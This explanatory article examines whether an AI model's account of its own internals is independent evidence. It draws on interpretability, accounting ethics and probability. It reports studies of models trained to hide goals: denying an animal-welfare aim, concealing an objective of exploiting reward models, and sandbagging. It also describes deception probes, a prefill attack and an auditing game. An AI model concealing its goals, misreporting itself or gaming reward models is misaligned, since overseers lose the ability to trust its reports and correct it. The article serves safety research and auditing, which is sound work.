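# Conflict of interest when an AI system supplies the evidence about its own internals

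## What it means for a model to explain itself, and what a conflict of interest is

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers design the training procedure but do not write the computation that results, so nobody can tell from the code why the model gave a certain answer or what it would do in an untested situation. Interpretability research tries to find out by examining the model's internals. Since 2023, researchers have used other language models for much of this work, and more recently they have begun to ask the model under study to describe its own workings, or to train it to do so. This is awkward when the purpose is to decide whether that model is safe, because the model being judged also supplies evidence for the judgment. Medicine and accounting call situations like this conflicts of interest and have rules for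 handling them. People disagree about how well the term fits a language model and how much should follow from it.

The *subject model* is the model whose internals need explaining. The *explainer* is the model, tool or person that produces the explanation. When the subject model is its own explainer, the result is a *self-explanation*. Any other explainer is *external*.

### Activations, features and labels

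A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation*, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. Each layer takes the list from the previous layer and adds to it, so the list at layer 20 is a running total of what the earlier layers added.

Single numbers inside the network make poor units of study, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers mostly look for directions instead. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space gives a weight to each of the activation's numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results measures how strongly the activation points along that direction. A direction that stands for some recognisable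 property is a *feature*. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. Without this requirement, a feature could track a property that the model never uses.

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. A dictionary for one layer of a modest model can hold 131,000 features. People cannot label that many by hand, so they use language models to do it, a practice called *automated interpretability*.

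The basic procedure comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Researchers collect texts on which a feature is strongly active and show them to a language model, which writes a short label for the feature. A second model receives the label, but not the recorded activations, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of some text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activations.

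*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for which a good label is "city names". An example with invented numbers shows how the scoring works. Suppose the recorded strengths on the six words "from Paris to NYC and Tokyo" are 0, 8, 0, 7, 0, 9. Working from the label "city names", the second model might predict 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, which gives a correlation of 0.99. With the label "capital cities", the prediction for NYC would be 0 and the correlation would fall to 0.79. The score can therefore expose a label that sounds right but is wrong, without anyone having to trust the explainer. But it exposes the error here only because the test text includes NYC, and the two labels would score the same on "from Paris to Tokyo".

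OpenAI applied GPT-4 in this way to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a small older model. Slightly more than 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or better, the vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, moved from neurons to features and made the scoring much cheaper. Their labelling model sees 40 short excerpts per feature. The scoring model then picks out which excerpts in a mixed set activate the feature, which is easier than predicting how strongly each one does. They argue that a feature is inactive on almost all text, so an explanation mainly needs to distinguish text that activates it from text that does not. They put the cost of labelling at about $200 per million features. The method is still in everyday use. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse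 Autoencoders* (2026), one of Google's small Gemini models writes a label of at most 20 words from 10 documents, and the same model then takes the prediction test on 50.

A good score shows that a label sorts texts well, but not that it names what the feature does. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one feature activated most strongly on the words "said", "in" and "statement", which suggests the newspaper phrase "said in a statement". Its label, a sprawling one about "structural elements in discourse", still scored 0.84. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it show no simple pattern. A label based only on those texts would miss this effect.

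### Asking a model, and training it to answer

Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, gives the example of a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. If the user asks why, the model will probably give sensible clinical reasons, but it generates them the way it generates any other text, and ordinary training does little to make them match the computation behind the diagnosis. The model may, for example, have diagnosed reflux because the user suggested it. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false explanation, which can look the same to a reader: *confabulation*, a plausible account that does not reflect the computation but is not intended to mislead, and *strategic misreporting*, a false account that serves the model's goals.

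A model can also be trained to describe its activations. Li and colleagues took features of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that already had labels. They inserted each feature's direction into the model's input as if it were a word, asked what it stood for, and adjusted the weights until the model produced the existing label. Then they tested the model on features it had not seen. They did the same for questions about how the output changes when an activation is swapped for one from a different text, and about which words of a prompt an answer depends on. In every case the correct answers for training came from external methods, either the label-and-score procedure or an experiment on the subject model, so the trained model's self-explanations may well reproduce those methods' mistakes.

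The training makes a large difference. Another language model scored agreement with the reference labels on a 100-point scale. The trained explainer scored 76, while the same model without the training scored 40 when given the directions and a prompt asking for a definition.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found a starker gap. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models in known ways and asked each whether anything had changed, mixing in sham runs with no alteration. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the answers scored 0.5007. A model trained to give this kind of report correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, with alterations along directions absent from its training. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to the activations, detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one of the untrained models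 and 75% in another, so their activations did contain the information. These models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and Ferrara leaves the question open for larger ones. In an earlier experiment, a large model sometimes detected a concept planted in its activations.

Asking a model to explain itself is still useful for some purposes. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the explanations models give when simply asked help an observer predict their behaviour, and help more than explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. This result and Ferrara's can both be true, because this one comes from a test of behaviour and Ferrara's from a test of internal events. Researchers use the term *privileged access* for this kind of advantage, which a model has in explaining itself over another explainer with the same data and resources.

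### How far the explainer stands from the subject

Training makes self-explanation harder to define, because a model with new weights is no longer quite the same model. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They freeze the subject model and train only the explainer, so what they call self-explanation is, strictly speaking, a copy explaining the original. External explanation is also hard to define because, as Barez and colleagues point out, many supposedly external explainers start as copies of the subject too.

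It is easier to think of a scale. The subject in the table is Llama-3.1-8B, and Li and colleagues tried an explainer from every row except the last.

| Explainer | Example | What it shares with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Llama-3.1-8B, unaltered | Everything, faults included |
| A fine-tuned copy | Llama-3.1-8B after training on labels | Its starting weights, and most of what they encode |
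| A sibling from the same developer | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-70B | The developer's methods and probably much of the training data |
| An unrelated model | Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba | The general design, and whatever public text both learned from |
| A simple mathematical tool | A lookup of the most similar feature that already has a label | No weights and no goals, though it works on the subject's activations |
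| A human | A researcher reading the excerpts | No components |

In practice, the lower rows of the table are less independent of the others than they look. A sparse autoencoder finds directions but doesn't label them, and the labels usually come from a language model, which sits higher in the table. A human interpreting the results also depends on what the tools display.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, also argue that independence comes in degrees. They use *substrate* for the components whose failures a system inherits: the model family and version, the fine-tuning data, the tools, the safety filters and the hosting. A human reviewer shares none of these with an AI system, though both may still fail on the same hard cases. They grade independence on how much of the substrate is shared, who controls the auditor, and whether the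 audited party could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an unrelated model that works only from the audited party's own narrative gets the bottom grade.

### Conflicts of interest and three threats

The definition of a conflict of interest that most people use comes from medicine. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson, in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), described it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as the patient's health or the validity of a study. The secondary interest, such as income, promotion or a favour to a colleague, is usually legitimate in itself. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts judgment more than other secondary interests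 do.

For a model that explains itself, the primary interest is an accurate account of its internals. The secondary interest is whatever else training has pushed its output towards. This could be users' approval, a high score or, in the worst case, a goal that the developers would remove if they knew about it. The comparison requires that something other than accuracy influence the account, whether or not a model has interests in the sense that a doctor does.

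Accountants have sorted the pulls into kinds. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA (2024), lists five threats to an auditor's independence in its code of ethics, and three of them carry over well. (A newer handbook exists. The changes that IESBA's *Now Available* (2025) mentions concern tax planning, outside experts and sustainability reporting.)

A *self-interest threat* is the danger that a financial or other interest will improperly influence an accountant's judgment. Its counterpart in AI is strategic misreporting by a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend. An accurate account of those goals would probably lead to retraining, so a false one serves them.

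A *self-review threat* is the danger that accountants will not properly evaluate earlier work on which they now rely, whether they or someone else in their firm did it. A model with a blind spot poses a similar threat, even if it has no motive to mislead. In the cities example, suppose the subject model has wrongly learned that New York is a capital. Its feature for capitals is then active on "NYC", and it labels the feature "capital cities". If the same model also checks the label, it predicts a high value for NYC, the label scores 0.99, and the mistake goes undetected. With a checker that knew New York is not a capital, the same label would score 0.79, and the mismatch would point to the mistake.

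A *familiarity threat* arises when a long or close relationship makes an accountant too sympathetic to a client's interests or too accepting of the client's work. A copy or sibling that explains a model is in roughly the accountant's position. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a model judging text tends to prefer what it would have written itself, and they expect an auditor from the same family to miss what the subject misses. A sibling arguably raises the self-review threat too, as a colleague from the same firm would. IESBA accepts that one circumstance can create several threats.

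The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which build on Thompson's work, state that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influenced anybody, and that finding one is a judgment about the situation, not the person in it. A conflict therefore doesn't show that anyone lied. A doctor with shares in a drug company has one, even though she may prescribe the right drug every time. Influence can also work without the person being aware of it, so being sincere doesn't rule it out.

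The National Academies committee argues against examining motives directly because outsiders can rarely establish them and trying would be intrusive. Intrusion is hardly a concern with a language model, since researchers examine its internals anyway. But its motives are even harder to establish, because finding out what drives the model was the reason for wanting an explanation. People accused of a conflict also often reply that others should judge their decisions, not their interests. The committee responds that those who depend on a decision often cannot judge it, or can do so only after the damage is done. This response is weaker here, at least for feature labels, because anyone with the recorded activations can score them.

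Not every threat disqualifies an accountant. Under the code, accountants first ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would find the threat acceptable. If not, they remove the circumstance that causes it, apply safeguards that reduce it, or decline the work. For someone auditing a model, that would mean finding another explainer, testing the model's account against something else, or doing without the account.

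## The argument that a model's account of itself is not independent evidence

Whether an auditor needs to look for another explainer depends on how much evidence the model's own account provides. The argument that it provides little has four premises. In this argument, a *sound* model has no flaw that matters for safety, and a *clean* account reports no such flaw.

1. The same weights produce a model's behaviour and its account of that behaviour.
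2. A flaw in the weights can therefore shape the account too, and can do so in a way that leaves the flaw out.
3. As a result, flawed models give clean accounts almost as often as sound models do.
4. A report favours one possibility over another only to the extent that it is likelier under the first than under the second.

If these hold, a clean account is weak evidence that a model is sound.

Two pieces of evidence are *independent* if, once the truth is fixed, an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. Each must still depend on the truth to be useful, as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. A model's account of itself can easily fail to be independent when an auditor uses it to back up a test of behaviour. If a misaligned model behaves well in the test because it is hiding its goal, it will probably give a clean account for the same reason. An auditor who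 treats the good behaviour and the clean account as two pieces of evidence is then counting the same evidence twice.

The first premise is nearly a plain description, but two runs of the same weights can perform different computations. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the explanation comes from a further run of the network. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees this run involves whatever drove the answer. It reports that a planted hint raised the rate of a wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet three of the four models tested credited the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. The argument still applies when an account has no connection with a flaw. The flaw can't influence the account, but the account is equally likely to be clean whether or not the model is flawed, which is the third premise in its most extreme form. Self-explanation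 can therefore be uninformative without any conflict of interest. The conflict adds a reason to expect the errors to fall mostly on one side, and to worry that they will persist even if training ties explanations more closely to the computation.

The second premise is only that a flaw *can* shape the account, and many flaws won't. A model that is bad at long division may accurately describe how it handles city names. The premise is most plausible for flaws that involve honesty, the pursuit of approval or the model's information about itself, since any account of its own workings depends on all three.

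### Three routes from the flaw to the account

One reason a model's account of itself may not be independent evidence is that the model may have a goal it has reason to conceal, the counterpart of an accountant's self-interest threat. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. For one of these, they instructed a model to care strongly about animal welfare and to steer users away from requests such as foie gras recipes. The instructions also gave a reason for secrecy, which was that users who noticed would stop using the model and so reduce its influence. The researchers collected responses written under these instructions and trained a model on them with the instructions removed. The resulting model discusses its aim in the reasoning it writes before answering, but denies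 the aim in its answer. Because the instructions also required the denial, this shows how a goal can lead to concealment, but not that it would do so unprompted.

Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal in many contexts, because a plan that spans many conversations is hard to carry out otherwise. Such a model could describe its goal but would have a reason not to. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a study of training models to explain themselves, leaves open whether their explanations would stay faithful if the models became unaligned and learned to deceive. Li's list of open problems in this field, which is explicitly not exhaustive, doesn't include models that have a reason to misreport.

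The same bias can affect both what a model does and how it explains it, even if the model isn't trying to conceal anything. The model that diagnosed acid reflux because the user had suggested it shows how this could happen. If training rewarded answers that users liked, it probably also rewarded explanations they liked, and "I said reflux because you did" is not one of them. Barez and colleagues list explanations that flatter the user under strategic misreporting, but a model can give them without any strategy. They also note that models may learn to give safe-sounding explanations that avoid setting off safety filters, even without explicit deception. This kind of bias may extend to how models describe themselves in general, since Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general.

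The remaining route is a blind spot, which leaves the same thing out of both the model's behaviour and its account of itself, as with the model that wrongly treats New York as a capital. A model could also have a blind spot about its own goals. Cooney and colleagues think it is likely possible to train a model that has misaligned goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest.

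It can be hard to tell which route is at work. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the open model Llama-3.3-70B with 52 trained habits. The habits all served a hidden goal of scoring well with reward models, the automated judges that grade answers during training. The researchers added an *introspection adapter*, a small set of weights trained to make models state what they had learned. With the adapter, the model described 16 of the 52 habits but never the goal behind them. The goal may have been in a blind spot, but the model's builders had also trained it not to disclose the goal, and that training may have survived the adapter.

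Even if a language model has no interests, and so no conflict of interest, its account of itself could still be biased or have blind spots, because neither requires goals. Having no interests would rule out only concealment. That would still help, because concealment is the hardest of the three problems to deal with. A model that is hiding something could adjust its account to fit whatever the auditor already knows. An auditor can measure a steady bias and allow for it, and a better question or more training may uncover what a blind spot leaves out, if the model has the information at all.

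Barez and colleagues classify failures by how the account goes wrong rather than by what caused it. Besides confabulation and strategic misreporting, they list *miscalibration*, where the model's confidence in an explanation doesn't match its accuracy, and *elicitation sensitivity*, where the explanation changes with the wording or format of the question. They add that models may tend to confirm whatever hypothesis a question contains. Both failures can affect sound models as much as flawed ones, so they make admissions less reliable as well as denials.

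### What a clean report is worth

The fourth premise is ordinary probability theory. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and then receives a clean report. Let p be the 10%, let m be the share of misaligned models that would get a clean report, and let s be the share of sound models that would. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of misalignment is now

p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × s).

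The same formula applies to a warning or an admission, but m and s are now the shares of misaligned and sound models that would get that report. The table compares an outside explainer with the model's own account, using shares invented for illustration.

| Report | Misaligned models that get it | Sound models that get it | Chance of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside explainer, clean | 30% | 90% | 3.6% |
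| Outside explainer, warning | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| Own account, clean | 95% | 99% | 9.6% |
| Own account, admission | 5% | 1% | 36% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned and 900 are sound. The outside explainer gives a clean report on 30 of the misaligned models and 810 of the sound ones, so 30 of the 840 models with clean reports, or 3.6%, are misaligned. When the models report on themselves, 95 misaligned models and 891 sound ones give a clean account, so 95 of those 986, or 9.6%, are misaligned. That is close to the 10% the auditor started with, so the auditor learns almost nothing from a clean self-report.

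The outside explainer in this example misses three in ten misaligned models and raises a false alarm about one in ten sound ones. The models' own accounts are right slightly more often, in 896 cases against 880, because they report that everything is fine, which is true of most models. High overall accuracy is therefore a poor reason to trust self-explanation when flaws are rare, because what matters is how accurate the accounts are for the few models that have flaws.

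The example only shows what would follow if the third premise were true, but there is some evidence for that premise. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models with implanted behaviours, one of which praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it while giving other people balanced feedback. Before the adapter was added, neither model ever admitted its behaviour, even when testers tried to extract an admission. Both had been trained not to confess, so this is close to a worst case. But Shenoy and colleagues also taught a range of behaviours to Qwen3 models of three sizes, mainly through examples, and without the adapter these models described what they had learned less than 10% of the time. If 90% of misaligned models gave clean accounts instead of 95%, a clean account would lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 9.2%. If all of them did, it would raise the probability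 very slightly, to 10.1%, because a few sound models make false admissions and misaligned ones would never make any admission.

Researchers had introduced these narrow behaviours deliberately. Nobody knows the rate for misalignment that arises spontaneously in ordinary training. The 30% for the outside explainer is equally uncertain, and if outside explainers missed as many misaligned models as the models' own accounts do, they would have no advantage.

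### When further reports add nothing

How much a second report helps an auditor depends on whether it shares the first one's errors. A 10% chance of misalignment is odds of 1 to 9. A clean report from the outside explainer is a third as likely for a misaligned model as for a sound one, so it cuts the odds to 1 to 27, which is the 3.6% in the table. A clean report from a second outside explainer with the same error rates, but unrelated errors, would cut them to 1 to 81, or 1.2%. If the second explainer makes exactly the same errors as the first, its verdict will always match, so the chance stays at 3.6%. Most real pairs probably fall between these two cases. If the second explainer repeats the first one's verdict half of the time and judges independently the other half, two clean reports bring the chance down to 2.5%.

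Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail together 10% of the time.

Counting the same evidence repeatedly is especially tempting with self-reports, because another answer takes almost no effort to get. Suppose an auditor asks a model a hundred times whether it has a hidden goal and gets a hundred denials. If the auditor treats the denials as independent, the estimated chance of misalignment falls from 10% to 0.2%. If all the denials have the same cause, the estimate should stay at 9.6%, where it was after the first one.

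This assumes that some misaligned models admit the flaw and the rest deny it however often anyone asks. Suppose instead that every misaligned model admitted the flaw in 5% of its answers, and every sound model made a false admission in 1%. A hundred questions would then produce about five admissions from a misaligned model and one from a sound model, so repeated questioning would help to tell them apart. Repetition averages out random variation, but it does not remove the effect of a cause common to all the answers. The two models that never admitted their behaviours seem to be examples of such a common cause. Other models are less consistent, as the next part shows.

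There is a standard formula for partly related reports. If every pair among n reports has the same correlation ρ, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. The formula appears in *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for AI agents, alongside a case that resembles self-explanation. A single model writes a skill, infers what the skill is meant to do, makes up examples and judges them. If it misunderstood the purpose at the start, every favourable judgment may inherit the mistake. *SCAFFOLD* also warns that the formula doesn't directly apply when the correlation is unknown, and for a model's reports about itself it usually is.

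The problem grows when AI systems produce most of the evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor is not secretly pursuing a hidden objective. Such an objective looks unlikely if the papers are treated as independent, but the real probability could be much higher if all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Even if the agent is hiding nothing, shared weights, training data and reward models are enough to produce related errors, and human reviewers with the same habits of thought may not notice them. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, which a formula based on pairs would not detect.

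According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model adopts another source's errors more often when they match an answer it already found plausible. This is a further reason to expect little from a sibling model that reviews the subject model's account, since the two may find the same wrong answers plausible.

### Admissions and denials

In the worked example, a denial moves the estimate by less than half a percentage point, while an admission from the same model moves it by 26 points. Almost every model denies having a flaw, so a denial does little to distinguish misaligned models from sound ones. Admissions are rare, and in the example a misaligned model is five times as likely as a sound model to admit a flaw. Courts have long reasoned similarly about people, giving more credit to statements that damage the speaker's own interests.

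The legal reasoning assumes that speakers know a confession will harm them. It carries over to a model that has something to hide, but a model with no goals loses nothing by confessing and may do so just because of how the question is worded. Cooney and colleagues put the same yes-or-no questions to the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B and to a version with the hidden goal of pleasing reward models. Both answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no when asked about a "secret" objective instead. When asked whether they had a hidden goal related to how they were evaluated or scored, the ordinary model said yes and the model that had such a goal said no.

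The ordinary Llama also made false admissions on 17.5% to 20% of questions about four behaviours it had never been trained to have. For two Qwen models, the rate was between 0 and 2.5%. These are shares of questions, whereas the example uses shares of models, so the comparison is loose. But they show how much the example's result depends on the assumption that 1% of sound models make false admissions. If 2.5% did, an admission would raise the probability of misalignment from 10% to 18% rather than 36%. If 5% did, the probability would stay at 10%. An auditor therefore needs to know how often a particular kind of model admits to things it hasn't done before giving its admission much weight.

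Training a model to report its flaws produces more admissions, including false ones. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter often made models with no implanted behaviour describe behaviours from the adapter's own training data. They also tried it on two models that other researchers had trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on tests. With the adapter, these two models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33% of responses, against 15.8% for models with other flaws. Given a 10% starting probability of sandbagging, the formula raises it to about 19% after a report of sandbagging and lowers it to about 8% when there is no such report. The asymmetry remains, though it is smaller than in the invented example.

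An admission is also more useful to an auditor because it gives a specific claim to investigate. If a model says that it invents citations, someone can look them up. A denial provides no such lead, and the claim behind it is much harder to support. For a single denial to lower the chance of misalignment from 10% to 1%, misaligned models would have to admit their misalignment in 91% of cases, assuming that aligned models falsely admit to it 1% of the time.

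Barez and colleagues recommend self-explanation for suggesting hypotheses and for quickly deciding what to examine more closely, but they consider it insufficient for three uses. It cannot by itself establish that a model has no hidden objectives or deceptive reasoning, it doesn't supply the causal evidence that a formal guarantee requires, and it is less reliable in adversarial settings, where the model has a strong incentive to misreport. They think better training could remove some of self-explanation's failures, but they still call for independent validation "to prevent self-serving explanations". In their comparison of research approaches, they rate both self-explanation and automated interpretability low for robustness to deception.

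## The case for outside explainers: errors that do not follow the subject's goals

The case for using outside explainers is that their mistakes, though common, don't serve the subject model's goals. When a sparse autoencoder fails to detect a hidden goal, the cause is usually something like a shortage of training examples, which would also make it miss a harmless property. An auditor can measure such errors on models with known flaws, reduce them by combining tools, and sometimes remove their cause. These methods work poorly on a model that adjusts its account of itself to what the auditor already knows.

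Training gives another reason not to rely only on what a model says. Ordinary training scores a model's text, not what a probe would find in its activations. Training a model to deny a goal therefore doesn't directly reward changing the traces of that goal inside it, though it may change them as a side effect.

Combining tools helps a great deal if their errors are unrelated. In the table below, the auditor has three tools, each with the same error rates as the outside explainer in the earlier example, and the chance of misalignment again starts at 10%.

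| When the auditor raises an alarm | Misaligned models missed | False alarms on sound models | Chance of misalignment after no alarm | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only tool gives a warning | 30% | 10% | 3.6% | 44% |
| Any of three tools gives a warning | 2.7% | 27.1% | 0.4% | 29% |
| At least two of three give a warning | 21.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 76% |

The better rule depends on whether a miss or a false alarm would do more harm. Either rule helps less if the tools make the same errors, as tools that rely on language models may.

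### What each tool misses

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from examples, so it tends to have no feature for a property that rarely appears in them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from image models. A search for a feature for purple underparts returned four pictures of birds, none of which had them, because the dataset contained too few such pictures for the autoencoder to learn a separate feature. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) treats this as a general weakness and proposes specialised autoencoders for the rare concepts of a particular domain.

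Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the dictionary may rarely or never activate. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, so that a feature for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. The common, clear features tend to reappear and the rare ones vary, so an auditor can catch more by training several autoencoders and pooling the results, though this takes more computation.

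The subject's goals don't influence an autoencoder's errors, because its training takes no account of what the activations are about. But a goal that affects one conversation in ten thousand is a rare concept, and the autoencoder may well miss it even if the subject does nothing to hide it. The autoencoder therefore probably misses hidden goals more often than common concepts such as city names. An auditor can partly make up for this by training the autoencoder on text where such a goal would matter.

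Probes fail in a different way, because a researcher has to decide in advance what a probe should find. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the...". The probes learned to tell from the model's activations which instruction it had received. The researchers then tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses, measuring the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. Guessing would give 0.5.

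The standard probe averaged 0.689. On one dataset from MASK, a benchmark of whether models stay truthful under pressure to lie, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations contained something that separated honest from deceptive responses, but a probe trained on examples from the same dataset may be detecting that dataset's quirks instead of deception.

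The wording of the instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation across 2,000 probes. An instruction about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697. The average rose to 0.797 when Natarajan and colleagues picked the best instruction for each dataset, but they picked after seeing the results, so this is an upper limit. They suggest combining several specialised probes, and note that earlier probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

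An auditor can correct an error like the probe's score of 0.374. If a probe is wrong more often than right, reversing its verdicts makes it useful, and here would turn 0.374 into 0.626. But the auditor would only know to reverse them after testing the probe on labelled examples of that kind of lie. The subject's goals matter indirectly here, because they affect what kind of deception it would practise, and nobody can train a probe on a kind they haven't thought of.

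Labels that language models write for features are also hard to check, because a feature comes with no correct label. *DECODE* (2026) notes that different explainers often produce contradictory labels for the same feature. Some of these failures start in the autoencoder, when a feature is active on unrelated texts and no label could be right. Others come from the labeller. According to *SAGE* (2025), labels written in a single pass often fail to cover features that respond to several distinct patterns. *SAGE* instead has a model propose several explanations, test them on the feature and revise them.

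A vague label can do as much harm as a wrong one. If a feature for deceiving evaluators were labelled "discussion of AI systems", an auditor searching a million labels would probably pass over it. Barez and colleagues also warn that a single labeller can repeat the same error across every feature it labels, and that models may report positive results selectively. They recommend trying different labelling models, testing the procedure on features whose meaning is known, and having people review a random sample, for example 5%, without knowing which labels the automated checks had flagged.

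The subject has limited influence over these labels. Its activations determine which excerpts the labeller sees, but the excerpts are usually ordinary text and a different model interprets them. A vague label for a dangerous feature therefore most likely has the same cause as a vague label for a harmless one, unless the labeller's goals also favour concealment.

### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

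In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried several of these tools on a known case. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Researchers later audited the same model with natural language autoencoders, explainers built from a copy of the subject.

The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. To create it, the researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They trained the model on about 520,000 generated documents in which a fictional Oxford study had discovered the biases. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases and left out the other five. The model then exploited those five in 45% of the cases where they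 applied, up from about 20% before the further training. It also picked up new biases from news articles placed in its prompt. Marks and colleagues take this as strong evidence that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 habits.

At first, when users asked the subject model why it named variables in an unusual style, it revealed its objective by mentioning reward models in 23% of its answers. One of the 52 invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to any response that admits their errors affect a model's behaviour. To further discourage such admissions, the researchers had another model write questions designed to extract the objective, then penalised the subject model whenever it talked about reward-model biases. On new questions of this kind, the share of answers that discussed the biases fell from about 40% to 3%.

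The teams knew nothing about the objective and had about three days. To succeed, a team had to identify more than 90% of the biases and trace the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself to its beliefs about reward models. Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which about one text in 10,000 was an invented document.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
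|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

A single researcher on Team 1 solved the game in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were active on the full stop. This was a poor place to look, and the researcher went through almost 200 features before reaching one about reward-model biases. The training texts that activated this feature most strongly included the invented documents.

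Team 2 started by talking to the model and listing its odd habits. The team found a feature that was active when the model suddenly changed the subject to satisfy a bias, for example by adding a film recommendation. Similar features led the team to planning notes that the model's builders had left in the data by mistake, and by imitating those notes the team got the model to show more habits. When the team gave the model a list of the habits, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model biases.

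Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue, a technique called a prefill attack. The opening imitated private notes and ended with "I should remember not to mention". Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when another search, for a recurring fictional name, turned up one of the documents.

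Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, found fewer than 15% of the biases and never identified the cause, although the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average when asked.

The only team to fail had nothing except the model's own words, which seems to favor outside tools. But that team lacked both the weights and the training data, and no team had the weights without the data, so it is unclear which of the two made the difference. Team 3 also got its most useful clue from the model's own text, by getting around the training that kept the model from revealing it. Another researcher, who tried an early version of the game with the same access as Teams 1 and 2, failed after nine hours.

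Marks and colleagues later found that Team 1 hadn't needed the autoencoder. They used a small model with no access to the subject to search the training data for texts close in meaning to Team 1's sentence about concerning behaviours. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. The feature may therefore have responded to the general topic of AI behaviour and revealed nothing that the subject was concealing.

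Other results favour the autoencoder more. When the researchers used examples of the behaviour itself, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, the text search usually failed, but the features could still lead to the documents. The features were also active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 of the autoencoder's million features were active on that marker more than 90% of the time. An auditor could read the labels of all 83 in a few minutes, and two of those features were about reward-model biases.

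This is the study's best evidence, though not conclusive, that a model can learn to keep a goal out of its answers while the goal stays visible in its activations. Marks and colleagues thought to look at that marker only after noticing one such feature there. The autoencoder had also learned from the invented documents, which discuss the objective openly, whereas a goal that arose by itself might never appear in anything the model read. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that autoencoders whose training included a small share of chat data learned worse features for the biases.

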